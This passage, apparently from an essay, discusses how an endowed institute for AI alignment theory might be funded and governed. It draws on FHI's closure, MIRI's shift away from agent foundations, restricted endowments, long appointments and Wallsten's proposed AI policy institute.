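FHI needed to be a separate legal body that could sign its own contracts. More money would not have saved it, because a university-owned endowment would have faced the same hiring restrictions. Wallsten draws the same conclusion from FHI's closure, arguing that universities design their rules to manage faculty and degree programmes, and that these rules did not suit an institute with outside funding and a higher public profile than its host department.

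Independence costs money, because a separate institute has to run its own payroll and arrange visas. General administration made up about a quarter of the Princeton institute's operating expenses in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025. An independent institute also gives up the use of a famous university's name, which FHI's staff were reluctant to do. Perimeter governs itself but avoids part of this problem by working closely with universities.

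MIRI was independent, but nothing obliged its leaders to keep the agent foundations team. Its net assets peaked at $29.6 million in 2021. A 4% payout would have supported only four researchers at $300,000 each, so MIRI never had close to enough to endow its whole staff. It could still have kept the team for years if its leaders had wanted to.

A donor can prevent such a change of course by restricting a gift to a stated purpose. About 65% of the Institute for Advanced Study's endowment is restricted this way, and New Jersey law requires its trustees to respect the intent donors stated when they gave. The trustees can spend the remaining 35% as they see fit.

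But a restricted endowment would have kept paying for agent foundations even if MIRI's leaders were right that it had little hope. A sensible donor would therefore restrict the gift to a problem rather than a method. A gift for "research on how to make AI systems do what people want" would have let MIRI replace its theorists with experimenters, but not with campaigners. If the gift had been for "agent foundations", it would have kept the theorists even if they had come to prefer another approach.

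Outside reviewers could recommend closing an institute that was making no progress. Wallsten wants reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival. He would revise or abandon his own institute if its research had not informed a single decision by a government or company within five years. This test suits policy research, but logical induction, which its inventors called impractical, would probably have failed it. Reviewers of an alignment institute would instead have to ask whether its researchers understand something they didn't before and can explain why they dropped the ideas they did.

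Long appointments would protect researchers from a hiring freeze like FHI's. If 15 people had three-year contracts ending at different times, none would be left after a three-year freeze. With ten-year contracts, ten or eleven would remain, and they would have had time to look for a new institution together.

But each ten-year appointment costs $3 million, and the institute can't easily undo a bad one. Most of FHI's recruits got no extension, so an institute that takes chances on unusual people should expect to let many of them go. Like the institute in Princeton, a small alignment institute could have both permanent staff and visitors. With five permanent researchers for continuity and ten three-year posts, it could try out more than 30 people in a decade.

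### Has anyone proposed one?

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed an endowed institute for alignment theory in 2025 or 2026, or pledged money for one, though donors may be discussing it in private. The closest proposal came in March 2026 from Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. He wants AI companies to provide a $250 million endowment for about 14 resident scholars. They would study how companies and governments compete over AI and which rules might work, and would leave the technical problems to others.

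His budget of $12 million a year comes to about $860,000 per resident scholar, partly because it also pays for a large visiting programme. At that cost and his 4.8% payout, supporting 15 alignment theorists would require an endowment of nearly $270 million. The $112.5 million would therefore fund a fairly bare institute.

Wallsten's rules on donors would suit alignment research equally well, since much of the new money for it comes from people who got rich from AI. Donors could not take back their gifts, sit on the institute's board or veto its decisions. These limits matter because the institute might conclude that its donors' products are unsafe. Resolution's founders had a similar reason for staying outside the AI companies. If they find only evidence that alignment is very difficult, they want to be free to say so loudly.

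The Cooperative AI Foundation, which works in a neighbouring field, already has an endowment. It supports research on how people, machines and organisations can cooperate. It intends to use the endowment for grants, so a theorist it supports would still need an employer.

Wallsten would first hire a director and four or five scholars with a smaller sum, then show donors their early work while asking for the rest of the endowment. The Santa Fe Institute grew in much the same way, from a summer workshop. Alignment theorists have taken similar first steps with AFFINE's seminar and Resolution's agent foundations team. However, Resolution has a single funder for now, and it hopes to raise larger sums to spend rather than invest.

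Finding someone to run the institute may be harder than funding it, because Resolution is recruiting from the same small group of experienced researchers. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since the endowment in the example would cost about 0.3% of what Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add to American philanthropy each year.
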